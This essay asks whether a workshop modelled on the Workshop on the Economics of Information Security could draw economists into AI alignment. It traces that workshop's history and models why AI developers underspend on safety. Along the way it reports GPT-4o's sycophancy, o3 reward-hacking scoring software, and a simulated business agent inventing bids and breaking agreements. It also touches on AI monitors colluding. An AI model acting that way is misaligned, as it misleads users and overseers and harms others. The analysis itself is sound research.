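# Could a workshop like the one that founded security economics bring economists into AI alignment?

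## What is the proposal, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most people who work on it come from machine learning, and they mostly use technical methods, such as changing how a system learns, testing how it behaves, or examining its inner workings. Economists study a related problem, which is how to get good results from people and firms that have different interests and know things the others do not.

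Computer security was once in a similar position to AI alignment. In 2002 an economist and a computer scientist started the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), which has met every year since. Security economics, the study of how incentives, markets and liability affect computer security, grew into a research field around it. The question is whether a similar workshop could bring economists into AI alignment.

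### A system that met its objective and missed its purpose

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models that ChatGPT ran on. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals stand in for what OpenAI wants, such as correct answers, safe answers and answers that users like. For the April update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This seemed sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

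The updated model flattered its users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had intended none of this, and it began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before launch, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

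The training worked in the narrow sense that it produced responses people rated well. But the ratings only approximated OpenAI's aims, and the approximation broke down once training optimized hard for them. This explanation was OpenAI's early assessment, and outsiders without the training data cannot tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from the other changes.

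It is hard to maintain that models generally behave like this because they are too crude to know that the behaviour, in this case flattery, is unwelcome. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes how o3, another OpenAI model, got top scores on some programming tasks by exploiting the scoring software instead of doing the task. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan kept to the user's intention, and it said no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably said yes. On one task, adding an instruction not to cheat had almost no effect. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one collection of tasks and in every run of a single task elsewhere. METR's human testers also earned more for higher scores, and METR knows of only one comparable instance among them, although it notes that they had simpler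 ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### From "how do we build it better?" to "who pays when it fails?"

In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much computer insecurity as a shortage of good technology. A common view at the time was that better access controls, cryptography and tools for spotting intruders would solve the problem. His main example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

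That last detail matters most to the argument. If security were only a matter of building more and better defences, the banks that spent more should have lost less. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, a memoir of the field's beginnings, recalled that the figures puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested that the law had shielded British banks from the consequences of fraud, so they got lazy. Some retellings leave out this puzzle. Tyler Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, an introductory guide, writes that British banks had less reason to invest. Anderson's version is stronger evidence that incentives matter, because a lack of spending cannot explain the British banks' losses, though heavy fraud may itself have raised their spending. The comparison also covers only a handful of countries.

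Around 2000, attackers began taking over large numbers of ordinary computers and using them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian observed that a computer's owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect the machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. The software already existed, but no one had enough reason to install it. He proposed that the operators of the networks the traffic came from should bear the cost of such attacks, since they could press their customers to install defences or supply the defences themselves. Anderson and Moore state the general rule in *The Economics of Information Security*: systems are especially prone to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer from the failure. Engineers are still needed once the incentives are right, because a bank that must pay for fraud still needs someone to find the weakness in the cash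 machine.

OpenAI bore the embarrassment and work of publicly reversing the GPT-4o update, but users who had believed the model's encouragement bore any consequences that followed.

### Five terms from economics

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. In Moore's example, a widget factory dumps sludge into a river. The price of a widget doesn't include the damage, so customers buy more widgets than they would if it did, and the factory dumps more sludge. A *safety externality* is harm from an AI system that falls on people other than its developer, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it.

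*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else bears the consequences of failure. A driver with full insurance may drive more recklessly because the insurer will pay for repairs. The British banks likewise took less care because their customers bore the losses. Moral hazard usually depends on concealment, since an insurer who could watch every journey would charge the reckless driver more. An externality doesn't require concealment, since a factory that pollutes openly still creates one.

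Economists call it *asymmetric information* when one side of a deal knows more than the other. The standard example is the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, which Anderson and Moore retell with round numbers. A town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might therefore offer the average value, $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so buyers realize that the cars still on offer are bad, and the price drops towards $1,000. Software buyers are in a similar position because they cannot check a vendor's security claims, so they have no reason to pay extra for security.

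The buyer of an AI system likewise sees little of the testing behind it. Outside evaluators can tell buyers more, within limits that the developer may set. Before METR (2026) could publish its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, because METR had received sensitive information.

A *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and whom you cannot fully observe, to do what you want. A homeowner (the principal) who hires an electrician (the agent) to rewire a house cannot see inside the finished walls. Guarantees, inspections and the hope of repeat business help give the electrician a reason to work carefully. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats alignment as a principal-agent problem,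 with the operator as principal and the AI system as agent. The worry is that a far more intelligent agent would know so much more than its operator that the operator could no longer get it to do what he wanted.

Both terms can be applied to a test by the company Andon Labs, which puts AI models in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In an earlier run, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, models were told simply to finish with as much money in the bank as possible, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, ended with $8,017 against $5,478 for its nearest rival. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, reached a record average of $11,182. In the process, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with competing agents and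 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The simulated customers and competitors bore the costs of this conduct, which makes the case an externality. Whether it is also a principal-agent problem depends on what the owner would have asked for in a fuller instruction, because judged by the simple instruction alone, the owner got exactly what he wanted. The results may reveal little about a live business, since this one was simulated.

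*Mechanism design* means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. When two children share a cake, for example, a parent can let one cut and the other choose first, so the cutter does best by cutting evenly. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), applies the idea to AI. Some safety proposals have one AI system monitor another, and the agenda includes the question of how to design rules that stop the two from colluding. The cake rule can also fail through collusion, if the children secretly agree in advance to split the larger slice.

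### The proposal and its three aims

The proposal is a recurring, open workshop where economists and alignment researchers present joint work. Anyone could submit a paper, unlike at a private meeting of invited experts, and researchers could respond to the previous year's papers. Anderson credited the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) with turning "occasional scattered observations" into a discipline, and WEIS now covers law, policy, business and social science as well as economics and security. Anderson was a founder of WEIS, so his account is better evidence of what the founders hoped for than of what the workshop caused.

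Such a workshop could serve any of three aims, and they ask for different things.

**Recruiting economists.** The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invites applications to a fund of over £15 million, which also covers other research areas. Careers are a harder obstacle than funding. The Effective Altruism Forum guide warns that economists like to study trade-offs, and that papers about extreme outcomes such as an existential catastrophe may be hard to publish. A workshop would help with careers if it gave newcomers an audience, collaborators and a line on their CV that their departments respected.

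One aim of the workshop is to produce results that a developer, an evaluator or a regulator can act on. OpenAI's trouble with the thumbs-up signal, for example, suggests a question that economists would recognise: how much weight should a reward put on a measure that flattery can raise? An answer would be of little use to a company if it did not fit the company's training process. The workshop therefore needs people from the laboratories to attend and share some of their data.

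**Giving a new field its own standards.** Alignment researchers who measure the same thing often have not agreed on how to define it. METR found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In earlier work on o3, METR counted an agent's attempt to read a nonexistent answer file as cheating, but conceded that the case was unclear. Referees who see many papers that face such questions can settle on a convention.

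The aims can conflict. A workshop meant to recruit people new to the subject should welcome their half-formed work, but it would have to reject some papers if it also wanted to set standards. Work that a laboratory can use may rely on data that the laboratory won't let anyone publish. A workshop could attract many economists every summer without changing how anyone trains models, and whether that would count as failure depends on which aim its founders chose.

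### Economics for alignment and the economics of AI's effects

"The economics of AI" usually means the study of what AI does to the economy. The *Call for Papers* (2025) for an Economics of AI conference in Barcelona in February 2026, for example, covers whether AI will displace workers, reduce inequality or increase market concentration. The Effective Altruism Forum guide notes that much of the literature treats AI as a topic in labour economics. *Economics for alignment* instead studies the incentives of AI developers and of AI systems themselves, and what would make both behave as intended. It would cover whether an accounting firm can trust an AI auditor that has learned to please its reviewers, rather than how many accountants will lose their jobs.

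The line is sometimes unclear. The same guide sketches a chain in which AI affects growth, growth affects inequality, inequality changes how people vote, and voters shape the regulation that speeds up or slows down a race between developers. Someone working on the first link might claim to be working on the last. A stricter test is whether a finding bears directly on how a system behaves or on how much care its developer takes. Without a test like this, counting the economists who work on AI gives little idea of how many work on alignment.

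An earlier series of workshops brought economists and AI specialists together to discuss future prosperity rather than alignment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on alignment, and his colleague Caroline Jeanmaire organised the series, called "AI Economic Futures", in 2020. CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020) describes a gathering of AI specialists, economists and science-fiction authors who were to develop policy recommendations.

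Nobody appears to have published a call for a "WEIS for AI alignment", or for a similar standing workshop under another name, though someone may well have suggested one in a talk or a private note. The closest match is a half-day workshop called "Incentive-Based AI Alignment". EC'26's *Workshops* lists it as one of ten on 6 July 2026 at a yearly conference on economics and computation. The alignment field's own travelling workshop series met in Seoul the same day. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* lists the series' usual participants as machine-learning researchers, AI practitioners and policy experts, and does not mention economists.

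## How did WEIS get economists and computer scientists to work together?

The workshop grew out of Ross Anderson's puzzle about the British banks, which he had written about as early as 1994. In May 2000, still without an answer, he went to a security conference in Oakland, California, and had dinner with Hal Varian, who had moved to nearby Berkeley. They had met by email while serving on a conference committee. Varian thought the puzzle was a classic case of moral hazard. Anderson recalled that they went on talking in Varian's car for about an hour.

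Varian had been thinking about online payment systems, several of which were competing at the time, and he believed that the rules on who pays for fraud had been critical to the growth of credit cards. He had also come across Anderson's 1993 paper on cash machine fraud. At the dinner, he offered a theory that made sense of the case histories Anderson had collected over the years.

### From a dinner to a call for papers

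Over the next two years the two men took several steps that another pair could copy, beginning with reading each other's work. Varian gave Anderson *Information Rules*, his book with the economist Carl Shapiro on the economics of information. Anderson was finishing a textbook on security engineering that summer, and he found that incentives connected case histories that had seemed unrelated. He asked Varian to check the economic arguments in the draft chapters, and he persuaded his publisher to let him release that material as a paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*.

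About 17 people came to hear the paper at the security conference where it formally appeared in December 2001. Two months earlier, a larger audience at a symposium on operating systems had liked one of its arguments, that Windows was insecure because Microsoft had to please software developers at least as much as users to beat rival systems. Engineers had usually blamed carelessness. The difference in audiences suggests that the subject had potential listeners but no regular venue.

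Anderson spent part of his 2001–2 sabbatical from Cambridge at Berkeley. In October and November 2001 he and Varian discussed security with other economists, including Shapiro and Suzanne Scotchmer, and planned the workshop. They used AltaVista, an early search engine, to find isolated articles that applied economics to security, then tracked down the authors and invited them.

One of those authors was L. Jean Camp of Harvard's School of Government. She and Catherine Wolfram, of Harvard's economics department, had written a paper that treated software flaws as externalities that people could trade. Camp recalled in her later survey of the field, *The State of Economics of Information Security*, that Anderson and Varian sent out an open call for papers alongside the invitations. The open call mattered because a search can only find people who have already published.

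Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, came to security from research on how firms budget for investment and reward their managers. In the late 1990s they began to ask how much a firm should spend on security, and found very little rigorous economic work on the question. In late 2001, while their first paper was under review, they learned of Anderson's paper and got in touch with him. According to Gordon and Loeb, Anderson invited them to join the programme committee before the first workshop was held, and they hosted the second a year later.

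The call for position papers went out in January 2002, and Hettinga forwarded it to a mailing list for cryptographers (*Workshop on Economics and Information Security*, 2002). Applicants had to send a position paper of one or two pages, and the organisers limited attendance to about 30 to 35 people to keep the event informal. They welcomed economists and security specialists, as well as people with experience in insurance, corporate risk management or law enforcement. A researcher who had never worked across the two fields could write two pages in an afternoon instead of spending months on a full paper for an unknown audience.

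### Two days in Berkeley

The first workshop almost certainly took place in May 2002, although Anderson's memoir, written ten years later, puts it in June. The organisers' own page, *Workshop on Economics and Information Security* (2002), and the call both give 16 and 17 May. Gordon and Loeb also remembered May, and their business school gave the same month when it reported on the second workshop a year later.

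Each of the two programme chairs led a session on a theme closer to the other's field. Varian, the economist, chaired the session on liability, which Anderson had raised in his work on banks. Anderson, the computer scientist, led one on whether technical mechanisms are incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by using them as intended. Gordon and Loeb, both accounting professors, led two more of the seven working sessions, Gordon on how much to invest in security and Loeb on economic theory. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician, chaired a session on the history of security economics, then a new field. Doug Tygar, a Berkeley computer scientist, chaired "Metrics and markets", and Li Gong of Sun Microsystems chaired "Other issues". The first day ended with drinks.

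The timetable lists the chairs but not the talks, though people who attended later described several. Stuart Schechter, a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed measuring a system's security by how much it would cost to break into it, which gave firms a number to track as they improved their defences. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn studied groups in which firms in an industry share information about security flaws. They drew on the economics of trade associations and, according to Camp, found that such groups are worth having even when some members give dishonest or incomplete information. Barb Fox of Microsoft spoke on the economics of technical standards.

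At the first workshop, Alessandro Acquisti, another doctoral student, challenged Varian, one of the chairs. Varian had argued in 1996 that markets for personal information could leave people better off, for example by sparing them irrelevant advertisements. Acquisti, who had worked with Varian on the subject for his thesis, showed that such markets might fail because people could not follow where their information went, they gave too little weight to future harm, and the market for privacy was small. Anderson credits this talk with bringing behavioural economics, the study of how people's actual decisions depart from the rational model, into the field.

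Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending was also a theme in 2002, and it shows what a shared problem can look like. Suppose that a firm has a probability *v* of suffering a breach that would cost it *L*. Its expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z* on security, the probability falls to *S(z, v)*, and the firm should choose *z* to make

[*v* − *S(z, v)*]*L* − *z*

as large as possible. The first part is the expected loss that the spending avoids, and the second is the spending itself. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb found that the best *z* never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A firm that expects to lose $1 million should therefore spend no more than about $370,000, even if more money would reduce the risk further.

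The result depends on the shape of *S*, which describes how well security spending works, and engineers know more about that than economists do. Kjell Hausken later argued that breaches more plausibly follow a curve on which spending at first gets more effective and then less so. On that curve, the best level of spending jumps from zero at a certain level of vulnerability and can go well above 37%. Gordon and Loeb published his challenge in a journal section they introduced. The 2006 workshop included a paper on their model by Jan Willemson. Kanta Matsuura of the University of Tokyo presented an extension of the model in 2008 and chaired a session at WEIS in 2026.

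### Growth, and then a steady size

Anderson says attendance doubled in 2003, to 60 or 70 people if the first workshop kept to its limit. In 2008, when Dartmouth's business school hosted, Tuck School of Business' *WEIS* (2008) reported more than 100 attendees, from countries as far apart as Japan and Italy. In 2012, Anderson still gave the figure as over 100. So attendance tripled in about six years and then seems to have stopped growing.

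The number of papers did not grow much either. WEIS (2006) lists 30 papers over two and a half days, and the 2008 programme lists 21. In 2021, when the workshop met online, the organisers received 38 submissions and accepted 15, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *WEIS 2021* (2021), a report on a blog by Cambridge security researchers. The 25th workshop met in Berkeley on 2 and 3 June 2026. WEIS's *Program* (2026) lists three papers in a 75-minute privacy session, and at that rate the six paper sessions had room for about 21. A field can be lively without its main workshop growing, but WEIS never brought in economists by the hundred, which is some reason to doubt that a similar event would.

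The organisers instead worked to keep the workshop going. They moved it from one university to another, and WEIS (2018) lists 14 different hosts or cities for the first 16 meetings. Each new host had to raise money, invite local colleagues and learn how the event ran, which spread both the work and loyalty to the workshop. The organisers also put the papers online and collected a selection from the first three workshops in a book. By 2006, Camp thought, that book and a textbook by Gordon and Loeb gave a teacher enough material for a course.

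Students also stayed involved with WEIS. Acquisti and Schechter both joined the programme committee within a few years. Acquisti co-hosted the 2007 workshop at Carnegie Mellon and chaired a session in 2026, 24 years after his first talk. Tyler Moore, who presented a paper as a Cambridge student in 2006, was a chair of the 2021 workshop and ran the 2026 session for short talks on unfinished work. By 2022, the US National Science Foundation was paying for students to travel to the event (WEIS 2022).

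WEIS was receiving several papers a year on the psychology of security, so in 2007 Acquisti, Anderson and the security writer Bruce Schneier decided to give the topic its own meeting, the Workshop on Security and Human Behaviour. It first met in 2008. They invited only about 60 people so that everyone could take part in the discussion, and kept WEIS open to anyone who submitted a paper. WEIS itself had been capped at about 35 people in its first year, so a founder can start with a small event and open it later, or run both kinds.

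### Where the economists came from

It is harder to tell whether WEIS recruited economists than whether it grew, because its programmes rarely list people's departments. The research session chairs give the fairest comparison over time, since there were six or seven in each of three widely separated years. The table classifies each chair by their main post at the time.

| Year | Economics department | Business, information or public policy school | Computing, engineering or mathematics | Company |
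|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | none | Varian, Gordon, Loeb | Odlyzko, Tygar, Anderson | Gong |
| 2008 | none | Tucker, Gordon, Telang, Acquisti | Camp, Anderson | none |
| 2026 | Arce | Acquisti | Liu, Camp, Matsuura, Biczók | none |

Daniel Arce of the University of Texas at Dallas is the only chair in 24 years' worth of samples to come from an economics department. The counts are tiny, and chairs are usually established members of the community, so the table is better evidence of who ran the workshop than of who was new to it. The counts also depend on how one classifies people with ties to two fields. Varian is an economist, but he listed an address at Berkeley's School of Information Management and Systems, where the workshop met.

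Economics departments supplied a small minority of the authors at WEIS 2008. Tuck School of Business' *Program Schedule* for that year lists 54 different authors. Forty-three worked only at universities or research institutes, eight worked wholly or partly for companies such as Hewlett-Packard and the insurer Munich Re, and three worked at central banks. Almost none gave a department, but at least three held posts in economics: Sang Hoo Bae of Clark University, Zhen Li of Albion College and Christos Ioannidis of Bath. The true number is probably a little higher, and the central bankers may well have been economists too. Several of the largest groups came from business schools, information schools and computer science.

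Counting participants by department understates the role of economics at WEIS, because some of the economists worked in business schools. Catherine Tucker, who chaired a session in 2008, trained as an economist and worked at MIT's business school. Susan Athey, the keynote speaker in 2026, is one of the best-known economists to work on technology, and she works at Stanford's business school. In her lecture, she asked why firms and governments do so little about catastrophic cyber risk when almost everyone agrees that it is serious, and how policy could change their incentives.

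The organisers seem to have deliberately sought out business school faculty. WEIS's *The Third Annual Workshop on Economics and Information Security* (2004) invites them by name, separately from economists. Accounting and information-systems researchers already studied how firms make decisions about technology, so security was a natural extension of their work. For researchers in economics departments, it was a departure from their usual work. A commenter on a blog post about the 2010 workshop wrote that many researchers did this work "on the side", because interdisciplinary work mostly does not advance an academic career. This is one person's impression, but it fits the table.

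An AI alignment workshop modeled on WEIS could probably attract people who know contracts, auditing and incentives without the support of economics departments. But WEIS offers little evidence that an annual meeting is enough to bring in the theorists who shape economics as a discipline.

### The practitioners who mostly stayed away

WEIS had more trouble with the people who ran security. The 2008 programme included one panel of corporate security officers, one of journalists and one of police and prosecutors, and Microsoft was among the sponsors. But in TaoSecurity's *Brief Thoughts on WEIS 2010* (2010), a security practitioner attending for the first time complained that researchers arrived with academic tools and then looked for data to use them on. In several talks, he wrote, the technique had become the topic and the original problem was "somewhere several slides back". He especially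 objected to papers that measured attacks by counting raw alerts from intrusion-detection software, because analysts who handle these alerts every day know that many of them mean little. He found the event very interesting but was not sure he would return.

Replies to the post gave some of the reasons. A regular participant said that insurers took almost no part, although the first call had invited them. He had asked many people at many companies what it would take for them to join a research project, and nobody would commit. They did not know whom to ask for approval, and they were afraid of the legal implications before they had spoken to a lawyer. Setting up a project could take months, and neither side had money for that. He said the 2009 workshop had made time to discuss this, but in 2010 the organisers gave more of the programme to papers and less to discussion.

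Sixteen years later the problem was still on the agenda. The 2026 programme included a panel of people from insurance and risk management, including staff from the broker Marsh and the insurer At-Bay, and one of its stated purposes was to discuss how academics and industry could collaborate. An alignment workshop would find the problem harder, because a security researcher who cannot get data from one bank can try another or collect it from the open internet, whereas only a few laboratories train the most capable AI models.

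### How much of it was luck?

Anderson said two outside events gave the field "a huge boost". One was the attacks of 11 September 2001, which suddenly made security important to many people who had given it little thought. He feared that an enraged overreaction would damage civil liberties and the prospects for peace, and decided that his best contribution was to build a systematic way of thinking about risk.

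The attacks can only partly explain the workshop, because the dinner with Varian, the textbook and most of *Why Information Security is Hard* came before them, and Anderson and Varian had already discussed a sabbatical together. They planned the workshop in the weeks after the attacks, but the January 2002 call is about hackers, monopolies and who bears the cost of failure, and does not mention terrorism. A year later, in the call for the second workshop, *Econmics and Information Security 2003*, Anderson (2003) also asked whether society spends too little on the police and the army, or too much. The attacks probably did more to widen the workshop's subject and audience than to cause it.

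The other event was the dispute over Trusted Computing. Microsoft, Intel and other companies proposed adding a chip to personal computers that would check the machine as it started and store cryptographic keys. They presented it as a security measure. Anderson thought it would do more to lock customers into Windows and Microsoft Office than to protect them, and in late June 2002, weeks after the first workshop, he published a widely read FAQ arguing this. That autumn, Craig Mundie, a senior Microsoft executive, flew by private plane to a conference in Toulouse to debate him.

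Anderson thought that this publicity was "perhaps" why attendance doubled in 2003. The organisers made use of it by inviting John Manferdelli, who ran the project at Microsoft, to give a keynote, and Anderson spoke on the implications for competition. Schechter and two colleagues contributed a paper arguing that the technology could help pirates as well as film studios, because a file-sharing network could use it to shut out sabotaged software. The academic setting may also have improved the argument. In *Trusted Computing at WEIS2003*, the anonymous critic Nomen Nescio (2003) thought that Anderson's original list was full of errors but called his later paper a significant improvement. Founders of an alignment workshop cannot arrange a public dispute like this one, but if one arises they can invite the company involved to speak.

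Both accidents had faded by the time the workshop reached its full size. Microsoft dropped most of Trusted Computing from the next version of Windows, yet attendance still passed 100 in 2008. By then, people more likely kept coming for the work itself. In 2004, for example, Eric Rescorla argued that publishing software flaws does more harm than good, because systems contain so many that fixing a few hardly helps, while attackers benefit from each one published. Rahul Telang replied that vendors would not fix anything without publication. Theory could not settle the question, and by the next workshop one of Anderson's students had collected data on it.

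More fundamentally, WEIS was lucky that several people had the idea of applying economics to security at about the same time. Camp counted early work at four institutions that had started without coordination. Schneier, who joined the first programme committee, wrote in *It's the Economy, Stupid* (2006) that he believed he and Anderson had reached the idea independently. Anderson and Varian could therefore find enough authors to fill two days, which they might not have managed five years earlier.

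Scattered work on the economics of security existed before WEIS, but it had not turned into a field. In 1991 a US National Research Council report included a chapter on why the market for computer security had not worked well. Anderson published on liability in 1994, and Varian on the economics of privacy in 1996. There was still no regular meeting or common set of problems until 2002. Online crime also grew over those years, and the problem became more pressing and better understood, so we can't know whether a field would have formed without the workshop. Still, these researchers did not start building on one another's work until someone brought them together.

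## Can economists explain why AI developers might spend too little on safety?

Economists and engineers at the first WEIS already had a common problem, which was how much a firm should spend to prevent a breach. An AI developer faces a similar choice about safety. But in Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, the firm suffers the whole loss, so it has every reason to spend the right amount. An AI accident may mostly hurt other people, and a developer may also fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. Economists have long studied both problems in other industries, the first through pollution and the second through patent races.

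### A developer that pays a fifth of the damage

Suppose that a developer is about to release a system that could cause one serious accident, with damage of $1,000 million. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the probability of the accident is 10%. Spending lowers it along the curve

*p(s)* = 0.10 × exp(−*s*/10),

where *s* is the spending in millions of dollars. The first $10 million cuts the probability from 10% to 3.7%, and the next $10 million cuts it to 1.4%, so each dollar buys less than the one before.

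The developer bears a share λ of the damage, through lawsuits, lost customers or repairs to its own systems. Other people bear the rest, as the owners of outside systems did when AI agents got into them in 2026. The developer chooses *s* to make its own expected cost,

*s* + λ × *p(s)* × 1,000,

as small as possible. Another $1 million of safety work saves the developer 10λ × exp(−*s*/10) million in expected damage. It keeps spending until that saving falls to $1 million, which happens at *s* = 10 ln(10λ). The table gives the results in millions of dollars, and the last column adds the safety spending to the expected damage to everyone.

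| Share of damage the developer bears (λ) | Safety spending | Chance of the accident | Expected damage | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 1% | 10 | 33.0 |
| 0.5 | 16.1 | 2% | 20 | 36.1 |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 5% | 50 | 56.9 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |

If the developer at λ = 0.2 raised its spending to $23.0 million, it would be about $8 million worse off, and everyone else would be about $32 million better off. It underspends even though it knows the exact probabilities and doesn't want to harm anyone. Better information about the danger wouldn't change its spending, which is why an economist looks first at λ.

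Most of the waste disappears well before λ reaches 1. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 saves about $21 million of the $24 million wasted, so even a law that raised it only partway could do a lot of good. But that depends on the shape of the curve. If safety work achieved little until a developer had spent a large sum, a modest rise in λ might have no effect, much as Gordon and Loeb's 37% rule fails under Hausken's alternative curve. Economists cannot supply the curve themselves, but people who train and test the systems might estimate parts of it, though they have few cases of rare accidents to learn from.

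### Liability, insurance and disclosure

Liability is the most direct way to raise λ. If courts made the developer pay for all the damage every time, λ would be 1. But some victims never learn that an AI system was responsible, and others cannot prove it. If victims win full compensation in half of cases, λ is 0.5. Courts could raise it to 1 by awarding double damages in those cases.

However, a court cannot collect more than the developer owns. Suppose the developer is worth $200 million and the accident does $1,000 million of damage. The victims win their case but recover only $200 million before the firm goes bankrupt. The developer therefore behaves as if λ were 0.2 and spends $6.9 million on safety, although the law holds it responsible for all the damage. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof*.

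A richer developer has the same problem with a larger accident. Suppose it is worth $1,000 million and an accident would do $10,000 million of damage. With the same curve, spending $46.1 million on safety would minimise total cost, but the developer spends only $23.0 million. It can't lose more than it owns, so its spending stops growing once the damage exceeds its assets. Total expected cost is $123 million, against $56 million at the better level of spending. An extreme catastrophe might also leave no court to sue in and few victims to compensate, so liability is weakest against the outcomes that worry alignment researchers most.

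Insurance can help if the insurer can see what the developer does. Suppose the law requires the small firm to insure against the full $1,000 million, and the insurer inspects its safety work and charges a premium equal to the expected damage. Safety work that reduces the expected damage then also reduces the premium, so the firm spends $23.0 million on it despite owning only $200 million. If the insurer cannot inspect the work and charges every firm the same premium, the firm has no reason to spend anything on safety. This is moral hazard again, and it can make insurance worse than no insurance.

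The firm would not buy this policy voluntarily. Its expected cost is $33.0 million with full insurance and careful spending, but only $16.9 million without insurance, because the victims would bear most of the losses from any accident. Insurers would also find it hard to set premiums, which they usually base on past claims, because there is little record of serious AI accidents. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault could cause losses at all of them at once and bankrupt the insurer.

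Disclosure works through customers. Suppose customers would suffer 30% of the damage and can see and understand the developer's safety work. They will pay less for a riskier system, so the developer in effect bears that 30% as well as its own 20%, and its spending rises from $6.9 million to $16.1 million. Disclosure does less for people who never bought the product, though published test results may help them win in court. Disclosure can also backfire, because a developer that expects lawyers to read its test results may run fewer tests.

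A government could instead require a certain amount of safety work or tax risky development. Either policy acts before anyone is hurt and does not depend on the developer's assets. But the government has to know the curve, whereas a court only has to measure damage that has already happened. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder still because the developer cannot withdraw or monitor them after release. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* lists as an open question which rules or liability could correct that externality. It also lists the question of what liability laboratories should face when their models hide misaligned reasoning from overseers, which it marks as written by an AI.

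### What would society choose to spend?

The worked example measures damage in dollars, so applying it to an accident that killed people would require a dollar value for lives. Governments already use such values when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the usual American figure, about $10 million per life, to the risk that AI causes human extinction. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's income per person in the United States, to avoid a 1% chance of death.

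Jones's model uses the same kind of curve as the worked example, except that some risk remains however much society spends. His baseline has a 1% risk of extinction that comes once, after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk to 0.75%. Jones counts only people alive today and finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,400 a year per person at the income he uses. This would cut the risk to 0.67%.

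Optimal spending depends a good deal on the assumptions. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people today also care about one future generation as large as their own. Jones also ran the model ten million times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but it was zero in a third of them.

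Those zeros matter for a workshop because they depend partly on how effective safety spending is, which only people who know what safety research achieves could estimate better. In Jones's model, the first dollar is worth spending only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the length of the period in years, and what people would pay to remove the risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones had to guess the effectiveness, and he gave equal weight to a very wide range of values.

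Jones compares his results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a death rate of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he admits that nobody can be confident 4% was the right amount. Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations.

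None of this directly shows that AI developers underspend. Jones calculated a target for society and did not measure current spending. But even 1% of American GDP is close to $300 billion a year, far beyond any plausible estimate of the world's spending on AI safety. He concludes that the laboratories' actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, but leaves others to model those externalities.

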